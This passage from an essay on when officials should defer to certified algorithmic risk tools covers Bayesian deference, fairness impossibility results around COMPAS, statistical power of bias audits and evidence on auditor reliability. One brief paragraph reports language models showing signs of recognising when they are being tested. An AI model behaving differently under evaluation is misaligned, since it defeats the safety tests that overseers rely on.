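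Whether the tool is an expert function for someone depends on what else that person knows. Suppose a certifier has shown that 90% of the tool's "yes" answers are correct. A clerk who knows only that the tool answered "yes" should then be 90% confident that the defendant would miss court. The officer has also read the defendant's file, so she should not necessarily be 90% confident. The 90% is an average over everyone for whom the tool answers "yes", and the file may show that this defendant belongs to a group for which the tool is more often wrong.

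Ned Hall distinguished two kinds of expert in 2004. A *database expert* has more information than you, while an *analyst expert* is better at judging what the information shows. It makes sense to adopt a database expert's probability directly if the expert knows everything you know and more. With an analyst expert, you should adopt the probability the expert would give after adding your information, e:

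P(q | e, and the expert's probability for q given e is x) = x

Adam Elga (2007) drew a similar distinction between deferring to someone's information and deferring to their judgement. He called an adviser a "guru" if you adopt their opinion after correcting it for anything you know that the adviser doesn't.

The tool may be better than the officer in both ways, since it draws on thousands of past cases and may be better at weighing a criminal record. But if it never received the letter, it lacks information she has. She should therefore treat it as an analyst and ask what it would have predicted with the letter included. She can calculate this if the tool is a points score with a line for employment, but she has no way to find out if it is an opaque network with nowhere to enter a job offer.

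Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, show that rules like Gaifman's break down when experts are unsure whether their own opinions deserve deference. They propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to let the expert's probabilities settle any decision, instead of settling it with your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called *total trust*:

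E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

If you totally trust an expert about a quantity X, then when you learn that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, your own estimate should also be at least t. Provably, you totally trust an expert about a quantity exactly when you expect the expert's estimate to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

Total trust doesn't require you to adopt the expert's probabilities. Suppose, adapting an example from Dorst and colleagues, that a risk tool gives a quarter of defendants a 100% chance of missing court, half of them 60%, and the remaining quarter 0%. The extreme ratings are always right, but only half of the people rated at 60% would miss court. An officer who knows this shouldn't be 60% confident when she sees that rating. But if she would otherwise start from 50% for everyone, she will do at least as well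 by letting the tool decide, however bad each kind of mistake is. Her gains on the clear cases outweigh any loss from the tool's exaggeration on the 60% cases. *Local Trust* makes the same point with an adviser called Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75% sure but still makes better decisions than the person she advises.

This is a good reason to prefer the tool to an officer who ignores it, but not to an officer who uses it well. An officer who sees a 60% rating and corrects it to 50% will do at least as well as the tool. The result also applies only to decisions whose consequences depend entirely on what the tool predicts. Jailing a man who has just found work harms him just as much whether or not he would have missed court.

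### Combining two fallible judgements

The earlier table shows how confident the officer should be when she and the tool disagree. Suppose that half of defendants would miss court, and that the tool and the officer are each as accurate about those who would as about those who wouldn't. The tool is right nine times for every time it is wrong, so if it predicts that a defendant will miss court, the odds are 9 to 1 that he will. If the officer predicts that he will return, her prediction alone gives odds of 4 to 1 that he will. Combining the two gives odds of 9 to 4 that he will miss court, a probability of 9/13, or about 69%. This matches the table, where the tool is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements.

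Both theories therefore advise her to predict that he would miss court, but they differ on how confident she should be. If she sets her own verdict aside, she will be 90% confident whether or not she agrees with the tool. If she weighs the two verdicts together, she will be 69% confident when they disagree and 97% confident when they agree, since both are right in 72 of the 74 cases in which they agree. A county that jails people only when an officer is at least 80% confident that they would miss court would jail this defendant if she set her own verdict aside, as the preemptionist advises, but would release him if she weighed the two together.

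In this example, the total evidence view gives more accurate confidence levels. If an officer is 90% confident every time, her confidence will match the tool's average accuracy, but she will be overconfident whenever her own judgement disagrees with the tool's and underconfident whenever it agrees. Constantin and Grundmann's argument fails here because the tool's confidence isn't the most accurate available to her.

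The assumption of independence matters, however, because the officer and the tool may both be misled by the same old arrest record. At one extreme, suppose she makes all of the tool's ten mistakes and ten more of her own. They then disagree in ten cases, and the tool is right in every one. At the other extreme, they never make the same mistake, so they disagree in 30 cases and the tool is right in 20, or about 67%. A certifier could find out how often real officers share the tool's mistakes by having them judge old cases before they see its answer. Without such a test, an officer who knows both accuracy rates still doesn't know how much her disagreement should count.

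The calculation changes if she has one strong piece of evidence instead of a general impression. Suppose, generously, that letters like the defendant's are 20 times as common among people who return to court as among those who don't, and that the tool didn't receive the letter and is equally accurate for people with and without one. The odds that he would miss court are now 9 to 20, a probability of 9/29, or about 31%, so the officer should expect him to return.

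In this calculation the letter replaces her general verdict, because that verdict already rested partly on the letter. If she multiplied in both, she would count the letter twice, a mistake people can make even when no AI is involved. She would get odds of 9 to 80, or a probability of only about 10%, which would be correct only if her verdict were independent evidence, reached without the letter.

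Constantin and Grundmann can accept the 31%. Their theory screens off the officer's general verdict but not evidence that the authority ignored. The officer should still use the tool, however, rather than conclude that it is no longer an authority on this defendant and drop it altogether. On the letter alone, the officer would be about 95% confident that the defendant will return, and the tool's "yes" should lower this to about 69%.

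### Evidence the tool may already have used

All this assumes that the officer knows the tool didn't have the letter. Suppose instead that the pre-trial interviewer asked about job offers, the defendant mentioned his, and the tool took it into account before answering "yes". If the tool is right nine times in ten even in cases like that, she should be 90% confident that he would miss court. If she counted the letter again, she would get 31% and might release someone who is very likely to miss court. If the tool never had the letter but she assumes it did, she will fail to count it and may jail a man who would probably have come to court.

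Hidden reasons are therefore a problem even for someone who fully accepts that the tool is reliable. The officer can know its accuracy, her own accuracy and the strength of the letter, and still not know whether the right answer is nearer to 31% or 90%. Both preemptionists and defenders of total evidence face this problem. The preemptionist needs to know whether the tool used the letter, and the defender of total evidence needs to know whether the letter adds any evidence to the tool's answer.

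Even if she has no other way to tell which of the two figures is right, her estimate should be closer to 31% than their simple average is. A good tool that had information about such a strong point in the defendant's favour would seldom have answered "yes", so the answer is some evidence that the tool lacked that information. This reasoning is correct, but it is easy to abuse, because an officer who overestimates the strength of her evidence can explain away every disagreement by concluding that the tool must have lacked some information.

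A tool can also use a fact indirectly. It may have no entry for job offers but include the defendant's age, schooling and work history, which help to predict who gets them. The score then already reflects part of what the letter shows. When a tool that is right nine times in ten outputs "yes", the officer should change her prediction only if what the letter adds *beyond* the tool's other information favours his return by more than 9 to 1. If only 4 to 1 remains of the original 20 to 1, she should still expect him to miss court, with a probability of 69%. The letter would need to add less if the tool were less accurate for people like him.

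### What a list of inputs would change

The vendor could remove some of this uncertainty without revealing its formula by listing every input on the certificate, as the assessment in *Loomis* listed its questions and answers. If nothing on the list concerned employment, the officer could be fairly sure that the letter added new information, apart from anything the tool had inferred from his age or schooling. She would also need to know when the data was entered, because even a tool that takes account of job offers can't have counted one that arrived after the interview.

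A list of the tool's inputs is less useful when the fact is on it, because an opaque tool may give an input almost no weight. If the tool weighs such facts accurately, the officer should accept the low weight, because the fact may matter less than she thinks. If it gave job offers little weight because hardly anyone in its training data had one, she has reason to count the letter herself. She can't tell from the list which is the case. With a language model that reads the whole file, the list might contain only "case file", and she couldn't learn from that which pages affected the answer.

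A better certificate would include test results, such as how much the tool's answers change when the certifier varies one input at a time. The vendor could also let the officer run such tests herself, so that she could add the job offer and run the tool again. That would come close to what Elga recommends, because the officer would see the tool's prediction with her information included. It would work only for facts the tool can accept as input, and only if the tool had been trained on enough similar cases to handle them properly.

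The certifier could also use court records to answer the officer's question directly, by calculating what share of released defendants with both a "yes" from the tool and a job offer missed court. If the share was 85%, the letter should hardly change her mind, and if it was 30%, she should expect him to return. Because this figure already accounts for both the letter and the tool's answer, she would avoid double-counting the job offer even if she couldn't tell whether the tool had used it.

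Such figures have two limits. The certifier can see outcomes only for defendants whom a court released, and they may differ from those it jailed. It can also produce figures only for facts that are common and recorded. Enough defendants might have job offers for it to produce a figure, but too few will have just agreed to donate a kidney to a sister who lives near the courthouse. An officer is most likely to have information the tool lacks when the fact is that unusual, and she then has to judge for herself how much of it the tool's output already reflects.

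## What a certificate can show about bias

The officer needs the tool to be accurate for people like this defendant, not only on average. A certificate that calls the tool "unbiased" may not show this, because the word could refer to any of several tests, and a tool that passes one may be unable to pass another.

### Meanings of "no bias"

The simplest kind of bias is *systematic error*, which is error in the same direction across all cases. If the tool gives released defendants an average 40% chance of missing court, but only 25% miss it, the tool overstates the risk.

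A tool can be right on average and still have *unequal error rates* for different groups. Its false-positive rate is the share of people who would have come to court that it rates high risk. Its false-negative rate is the share of people who would have missed court that it rates low risk. If the false-positive rate is 20% in one group and 9% in another, people in the first group who would have come to court are more than twice as likely as those in the second to get a rating that could put them in jail.

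A score is calibrated if 30% of the people with a score of 30% miss court, and likewise for every other score. Calibration is *unequal* when the same rating goes with different outcomes in different groups. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* found an example in Broward County, Florida. Of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. An official who read the rating the same way for both would have overestimated the women's risk. The developer, Northpointe, offered a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it.

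The last meaning is *partiality towards the maker's interests*. Suppose the vendor of the officer's tool also sells ankle monitors. If the tool exaggerated everyone's risk, the vendor would sell more monitors, but comparisons between groups would not reveal this because the tool would treat all groups alike. A certifier could catch it by comparing predictions with outcomes. Partiality is harder to detect in a program that recommends medicines, which could favour its maker's drug over an equally good rival without ever giving bad advice. A certifier might find this only by swapping the brand names and checking whether the recommendation changed.

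Even these kinds of bias can each be tested in different ways. Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* lists at least seven ways a tool's outputs could count as equal between groups, including equal proportions of high-risk ratings and an equal ratio of false positives to false negatives.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 reporters at the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County with their criminal records in the two years after they were scored. They counted a new arrest as reoffending and a medium or high rating as "higher risk". Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black people and 23% of white people had been rated higher risk. Among those who reoffended, 28% of black people and 48% of white people had been rated low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

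The maker's public statement, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. Northpointe argued that a rating meant much the same for both races, and ProPublica's own figures largely support this. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed the data with all three risk levels in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. The police rearrested 35% of black and 29% of white defendants rated low risk, 56% and 53% of those rated medium, and 75% and 73% of those rated high. The paper also points out that educational and psychological testing already had accepted standards for judging whether a test is biased, based on whether it predicts in the same way for each group, and that ProPublica hadn't applied them.

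The two sides therefore disagreed much less about the data than about the meaning of "bias". In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica repeated that about 60% of those rated higher risk committed new crimes, whether they were black or white. Its complaint was about whom the wrong predictions harmed. Hamilton, in the *UC Davis Law Review Online*, treats the choice of which errors to count as a rhetorical strategy, and lists a conflict of interest among the things that went unmentioned. Northpointe defended its product with a test the product passed, and the officer should expect her own vendor to do the same if it can choose the test.

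Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later reported an important error in the data sets ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate. But the two tests would conflict even with perfect data.

### Why passing one test can mean failing another

In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. These are the groups' *base rates*. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that unequal base rates force a tool to fail at least one of the tests, unless it makes no mistakes. Let p be a group's base rate, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of high-risk ratings that turn out to be right. With FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates, every tool satisfies this equation:

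FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false-negative rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. In the following example, each group has 1,000 defendants, and group A has the higher base rate.

| | Tool 1, group A | Tool 1, group B | Tool 2, group A | Tool 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would miss court | 500 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
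| Rated high risk among these | 300 | 180 | 300 | 180 |
| Would come to court | 500 | 700 | 500 | 700 |
| Rated high risk among these | 100 | 60 | 100 | 140 |
| False-negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 9% | 20% | 20% |
| High-risk ratings that are right | 75% | 75% | 75% | 56% |

Tool 1 passes Northpointe's test but fails ProPublica's. Tool 2 passes ProPublica's test, but only because it wrongly rates 80 more people in group B as high risk, which gives an officer much less reason to believe a "high risk" rating for someone in that group. A certifier could honestly call either tool unbiased by using the test that the tool passes.

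Base rates account for much of the gap in false-positive rates in Broward County. If black defendants had reoffended at the white rate, and COMPAS had kept the same predictive value and false-negative rate for them, their false-positive rate would have been about 27% instead of 45%, according to the equation.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who would miss court have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who would return. They showed that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or perfect prediction is possible.

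The reason is fairly simple. If a score is calibrated, its average in a group equals the group's base rate. Let x be the average score of people who would miss court and y the average score of people who would return. If x and y are the same in both groups of the example, then:

Group A: 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

Group B: 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means that the tool gives everyone a risk of either 0 or 1 and is always right. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The result also applies to people who assign risk scores, so the county would face the same limit if it returned to the officer's own estimates.

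Developers can choose which test the tool fails, but each choice has a drawback. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS could have matched the white false-positive rate at the same predictive value only by missing about 70% of the black defendants who went on to reoffend. Another method is to use a different cut-off for each group. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), again with base rates of 50% and 30%, lowering the cut-off to 0.30 for the group with the lower base rate raises its false-positive rate to 26.9%, level with the other group's. But some people in that group would then be rated high-risk at scores that are rated low-risk in the other group.

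The base rates themselves might change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a tool can have both equal error rates and equal predictive values when people change their behavior in response to it. Given Chouldechova's equation, this requires the base rates to become equal, unless the tool never wrongly rates anyone high risk. But defendants can hardly respond to a formula they know nothing about, so a secret tool is unlikely to equalize base rates this way.

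The size of a failure also matters. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) proved that when scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, unequal calibration and unequal average scores, suitably weighted, add up to a fixed "unfairness budget". The budget is the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the people who have the outcome and its share of those who don't. In the example, group A makes up 62.5% of those who would miss court and 41.7% of those who would return, a difference of about 0.21. If the tool's mean squared error is 0.20, the budget is about 0.042. Halving the error halves the budget, so a more accurate tool has less unfairness to distribute. However, the budget is a net figure, so unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other.

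Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite checklist of tests can certify fairness. Most such tests compare the average of some quantity in two groups. But two groups can have the same average age even if everyone in one is 40 and the other is half 20-year-olds and half 60-year-olds. A test of how widely the ages vary would reveal this difference but could miss others. The theorem's standard is very demanding, because it counts any difference between the groups' data as a possible failure, and many differences are unfair to nobody. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that adding well-chosen tests reduces the largest difference that could remain undetected, so a longer checklist is still worth having.

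To decide what to believe about the defendant, the officer mainly needs the tool to be calibrated for people like him, because she wants to know how often a "high risk" rating is right. Unequal error rates matter more to whether the county should use the tool, since they affect who is jailed by mistake. But a calibrated tool can still be a poor one. A tool that gave everyone in a neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average risk could be perfectly calibrated while ignoring this defendant's record of never missing court.

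### How uncertainty about bias limits deference

Suppose the officer estimates risk on a scale from 1 to 10, and her own estimate for the defendant is 3. She measures her uncertainty by its variance, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth. Hers is 4, so she is typically off by about two points. The tool's output has three parts:

output = truth + bias + noise

Noise is the part of the error that is peculiar to one case, such as a misheard answer in an interview, and has a variance of 1. Bias is the part that the tool repeats in every case of this kind. The officer knows neither its size nor its direction, and her uncertainty about it has a variance of 4. If the three parts are independent and follow bell curves, the weight she should give the output is:

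weight = 4/(4 + 4 + 1) = 4/9, or about 0.44

The first 4 in the denominator is her own variance, the second is the bias variance, and the 1 is the noise variance. If the tool's output is 8, she should move 44% of the way from 3 to 8, which gives a new estimate of about 5.2.

Now suppose that a trustworthy certificate reduces the bias variance to 0.25. The weight rises to 4/5.25, or about 0.76, and her new estimate is 6.8. The tool and its output haven't changed, but she should defer to the tool much more because she has less reason to suspect a large bias. Removing all doubt about bias would raise the weight only to 0.80, so a certifier can achieve most of the possible increase without proving that the bias is exactly zero. Even then, her own estimate would keep a weight of 0.20 because of the noise.

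*Unknown* bias limits deference here. If the certifier found that the tool's scores were exactly two points too high for men of the defendant's age, the officer could subtract two points and treat the corrected score as unbiased. She would then have more reason to defer to a tool with a measured bias than to one certified as having "no bias" after a superficial test.

Noise also does less harm than bias when an office uses the tool many times. In the average score of 100 defendants, the noise variance falls from 1 to 0.01, while the bias variance stays at 4. If the tool's scores are biased upwards, the county will jail too many people, and processing more cases won't correct this. Adding a second tool may not help much either. If two tools have independent errors as large as those in the example, the officer should give their average a weight of about 0.62. If they share the same bias, perhaps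 because they were trained on the same arrest records, the weight is only about 0.47, hardly more than for one tool.

A certifier can detect bias by comparing thousands of ratings with what happened later, because the noise largely cancels out and the bias remains.

### How far a certificate should raise confidence

A tool is "sound" if its bias is small enough to meet the certifier's standard. Suppose half of the tools that vendors submit are sound, and the certifier passes 95% of the sound tools and 20% of the biased ones. Out of 100 sound and 100 biased tools, it will certify 95 sound tools and 20 biased ones. The officer who sees one of these 115 certificates should therefore be about 83% confident that the tool is sound.

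A more lenient certifier might also pass 95% of sound tools but pass 70% of biased ones. Of its 165 certificates, 95 would go to sound tools, so the officer should be only about 58% confident that a certified tool is sound, compared with 50% without any certificate. The two certifiers might word their certificates identically, so she has to judge which kind she has from the certifier's methods and incentives.

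The confidence a certificate justifies also depends on the share of submitted tools that are sound. If only one in five is sound, a certificate from the strict certifier justifies about 54% confidence and one from the lenient certifier about 25%. A second strict certificate would raise the original 83% to about 96%, but only if the second certifier's mistakes were independent of the first one's.

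These probabilities determine how much weight the officer should give the output. Suppose the bias variance is 0.25 for sound tools and 7.75 for biased ones, which averages to the original 4 when both are equally likely. With the strict certificate, the average falls to about 1.55 and the best fixed weight rises from 0.44 to 0.61. With the lenient certificate, the weight rises only to 0.47. A weight of 0.76 would be right only if she were certain that the tool was sound. She should also reduce the weight when an output is very far from what she expected, because that is some evidence of bias.

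### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a tool is wrong about 10% of one group and 12% of another. To have a good chance of detecting this, a certifier needs roughly 3,800 cases from each group. This assumes the usual 5% significance level, meaning that the test would find a false difference between equally accurate groups 5% of the time, and 80% power, meaning that it would detect the real difference 80% of the time. The standard approximation for two error rates, a and b, is:

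cases per group ≈ 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)]/(a − b)²

Small differences between groups take many cases to detect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. Telling a rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 cases per group, while telling 10% from 11% takes nearly 15,000.

A certifier that ran this test on 3,800 cases per group, and passed every tool for which it found no significant difference, would, like the strict certifier, pass 95% of tools with equal error rates and 20% of tools with the two-point gap. With only 500 cases per group, it would still pass 95% of the equal tools but also about 83% of the unequal ones. If both kinds were equally common, its certificate should raise the officer's confidence that a tool has equal error rates from 50% to just 53%. The officer therefore needs to know the number of cases, because a true report of "no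 significant difference" can be nearly worthless.

A certifier can calculate false-positive rates only from people who would have come to court or, in the COMPAS data, people who did not reoffend. ProPublica had data on 1,795 black defendants and 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend. These samples were easily large enough to establish a difference between rates of 45% and 23%, but too small to tell 10% from 12% reliably. Because 51% of the black defendants reoffended, a certifier would have to follow about 7,800 to find the 3,800 non-reoffenders needed for that comparison.

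Small groups are the hardest to test. Suppose a certifier finds only ten people from the defendant's neighbourhood, and the tool is right about all of them. A tool that was wrong about one person in ten would still get all ten right about 35% of the time. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues note in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2026) that people rarely check whether models are calibrated within groups, and that uncertain predictions are concentrated in groups with little data. So the certificate is likely to be least informative about the people the officer has most reason to worry about.

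Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false finding. If a certifier runs 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level on a tool with no real differences between groups, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one false difference. It can demand stronger evidence for each comparison, but then it needs even more cases to detect a real difference. If it tests only a few groups, it may leave out one that matters. The COMPAS dispute, for example, was about black and white defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) studied Hispanic defendants awaiting trial and reported evidence of disparate impact on them.

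### New populations and new versions

One objection Flores and colleagues made to ProPublica's study was that it examined people awaiting trial, while Northpointe had developed the COMPAS reoffending scales for people under supervision after their cases were decided. Broward County also used those scales on people awaiting trial, so the objection applies to the county's practice as well as to the study.

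The meaning of a rating can change even when the tool's use stays the same. Suppose the county starts sending text reminders, and the share of group A who would miss court falls from 50% to 20%. If the tool's false positive rate stays at 20% and its false negative rate at 40%, it will now rate 280 of every 1,000 people in the group high risk, and only 120 of them would miss court. The share of high-risk ratings that are right falls from 75% to 43%. A certifier that rechecked only the error rates would find no change, although the officer should now trust a high-risk rating much less.

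Updates to the tool can do similar damage. Suppose a new version changes 1% of ratings. Overall accuracy can't move by more than one percentage point, but if the changes all fall on a group that makes up 2% of defendants, half of that group's ratings have changed. A certifier can check for this by running old cases through both versions and seeing whose ratings differ.

It is harder to know what a test covers when the tool is a general-purpose language model, because people can use it in so many settings. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Some models also show signs of recognising tests. Anthropic reported in a 2026 system card that its Sonnet 5 model put such awareness into words significantly more often than earlier models.

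### When the right answer is in dispute

All these tests compare the tool's outputs with a correct answer, or *ground truth*. For the officer's tool, a certifier can check whether released defendants came to court. Reoffending is harder to observe. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending in the Broward data probably did.

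If the police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, a test that relies on police records is biased. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 60% of the offenders in one group and 30% in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 24% and 12%. A tool that predicted those rates would look perfectly calibrated, even though they differ only because of policing. Testing it on more cases wouldn't help, because the records would be biased in the same way.

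Past decisions can be equally misleading. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes a program that a British medical school developed in the 1980s to sort applications, modelled on its earlier admissions. The people who made those decisions had apparently discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program did the same. A certifier who tested the program by comparing its choices with the school's would have counted the discrimination as accuracy.

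People sometimes agree on what a system did but disagree on whether it was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a system that selects people for job interviews. Its provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. By the provider's standard this is a sign of unfairness, but the employer may reasonably judge the selection fair, because the sample is so small that picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. Meeting the provider's standard also wouldn't settle whether the selection was lawful, because EU discrimination law has relied less on fixed statistical thresholds than on context and judges' intuition.

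Laux and Ruschemeier think legal proceedings have no correct outcome independent of the procedure, so the only way to assess a court's decision is through another legal procedure, such as an appeal. On this view, a certifier can check the tool's prediction that the defendant will miss court, at least if the court releases him, but no set of test cases can show whether the officer should jail him.

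## How dependable certifiers are

A certificate is good evidence only if the certifier ran proper tests and reported the results honestly. Schmidt and Blatt think users in liberal democracies can usually count on this. AI certification is too new to have much of a record, but private inspectors have been checking factories, websites and bonds for decades. Economists have measured how often their reports were accurate.

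### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires many factories to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who visits three times and measures pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) investigated whether the reports were true and whether different incentives would improve them.

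The system had strict rules. Every member of an audit team needed a relevant degree, the regulator recertified the teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

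Duflo and colleagues sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' pollution measurements at the same places. Auditors working under the usual system had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% of factories over it, so fewer than half of the passing reports could have been true. The auditors had also put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

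About half of the 473 factories, picked at random, then spent two years under a different system. The researchers randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the more accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

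Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Assuming auditors never reported a clean factory as a dirty one, the share of "compliant" readings that were true rose from about 66% to about 92%. The factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties.

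Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories that hadn't hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme. This gives an officer less reason to trust a certifier's credentials, because the same qualified people gave different answers depending on who chose them, who paid them and whether anybody checked.

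The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Rechecking is a weak threat if lenient auditors still attract more customers, and a higher fee achieves little if nobody finds out who did the work. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. But rechecking might be easier for software than for smoke. If the vendor and the courts allow it, a second tester can run the same version of a risk tool on the same court records and should get the same error rates.

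### Seals for trustworthy websites

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied the seals that websites display to reassure visitors. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that had Edelman on its advisory board. Its software signed up for each site's emails with a fresh address, installed the site's programs on a test machine, and recorded any spam or spyware. Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 50 (5.4%) turned out to be untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal.

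A seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. Here, the untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have one. The difference remained when Edelman accounted for the sites' popularity, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or asked for email addresses.

Part of the explanation is who applied for the seal. TRUSTe's founding members were respectable companies that hoped to avoid government regulation, and their reputation made the seal attractive to sites with a greater need to improve their own. None of the 28 sites with the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, judging by their later behaviour, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 sites with it in January 2006.

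Economists call this *adverse selection*, and it can undermine even a careful certifier. The strict certifier in the earlier example passes 95% of sound tools and 20% of biased ones. If makers of biased tools were five times as likely to apply as makers of sound ones, a certified tool would be slightly more likely to be biased than an uncertified one.

TRUSTe doesn't seem to have been especially careful. It relied mostly on applicants' self-assessments and revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required a member to change its practices. A site paid up to $7,999 a year for the seal, so every rejection cost TRUSTe money.

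TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion. It called its process rigorous and reported that 12% of applicants on average didn't earn certification, and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. But failing 12% of applicants could be harsh or lenient, depending on how many were dishonest.

The two sides were also measuring different things. SiteAdvisor gave one certified site an email address, which then received 485 emails a week from many senders. The site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, and TRUSTe had no rule about the number of emails. TRUSTe could therefore have applied its standard correctly and still misled visitors. They took the seal to mean that a site behaved well, but it mainly meant that the site had disclosed its practices. An AI certificate can mislead in the same way if it confirms that a vendor has written a policy on bias and the officer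 takes it to mean that the tool is unbiased.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had stricter rules. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites, about 1%, were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones could be due to chance. Few sites applied, approval was slow, and BBBOnLine closed the programme to new applicants. A strict certifier can lose business to a lenient one when customers can't tell their seals apart.

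### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Borrowers usually pay for these ratings, which regulators in many countries rely on. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many securities built from risky home loans, which later lost much of their value.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest this was not an honest mistake, even though few people foresaw the crisis. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within one agency, one that dealt with customers and one that monitored ratings afterwards. The monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately, and the gap between the teams' accuracy predicted which securities the agency would later downgrade. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The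 ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

Griffin and Tang's result is more worrying for an overseer. One team at the agency was producing better ratings, but customers saw the other team's work. An officer who asked whether the agency was competent would have received an accurate answer and been reassured by it.

Reforms have mostly kept the basic arrangement, in which the party being certified chooses and pays the certifier. In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the credit rating agencies to charge for their ratings upfront, which makes it harder for a borrower to withhold payment until it gets the rating it wants, but the borrower still chooses the agency. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

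### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose among job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results. For each sex and race, the auditor reports an *impact ratio*, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city sets no minimum.

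Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for audits by 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 reports. Nobody can say how many were missing, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. It does only if the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

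The published results looked excellent, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But people who worked in the industry said in interviews for Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024) that, in their experience, many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Employers have a clear motive to hide bad results. Wright and colleagues calculate that breaking the city's law could cost at most $547,500 a year, while publishing a bad ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. They can't prove that employers hid bad results, but they note that their data fit that explanation. If employers did, the public record would look good however biased the tools were.

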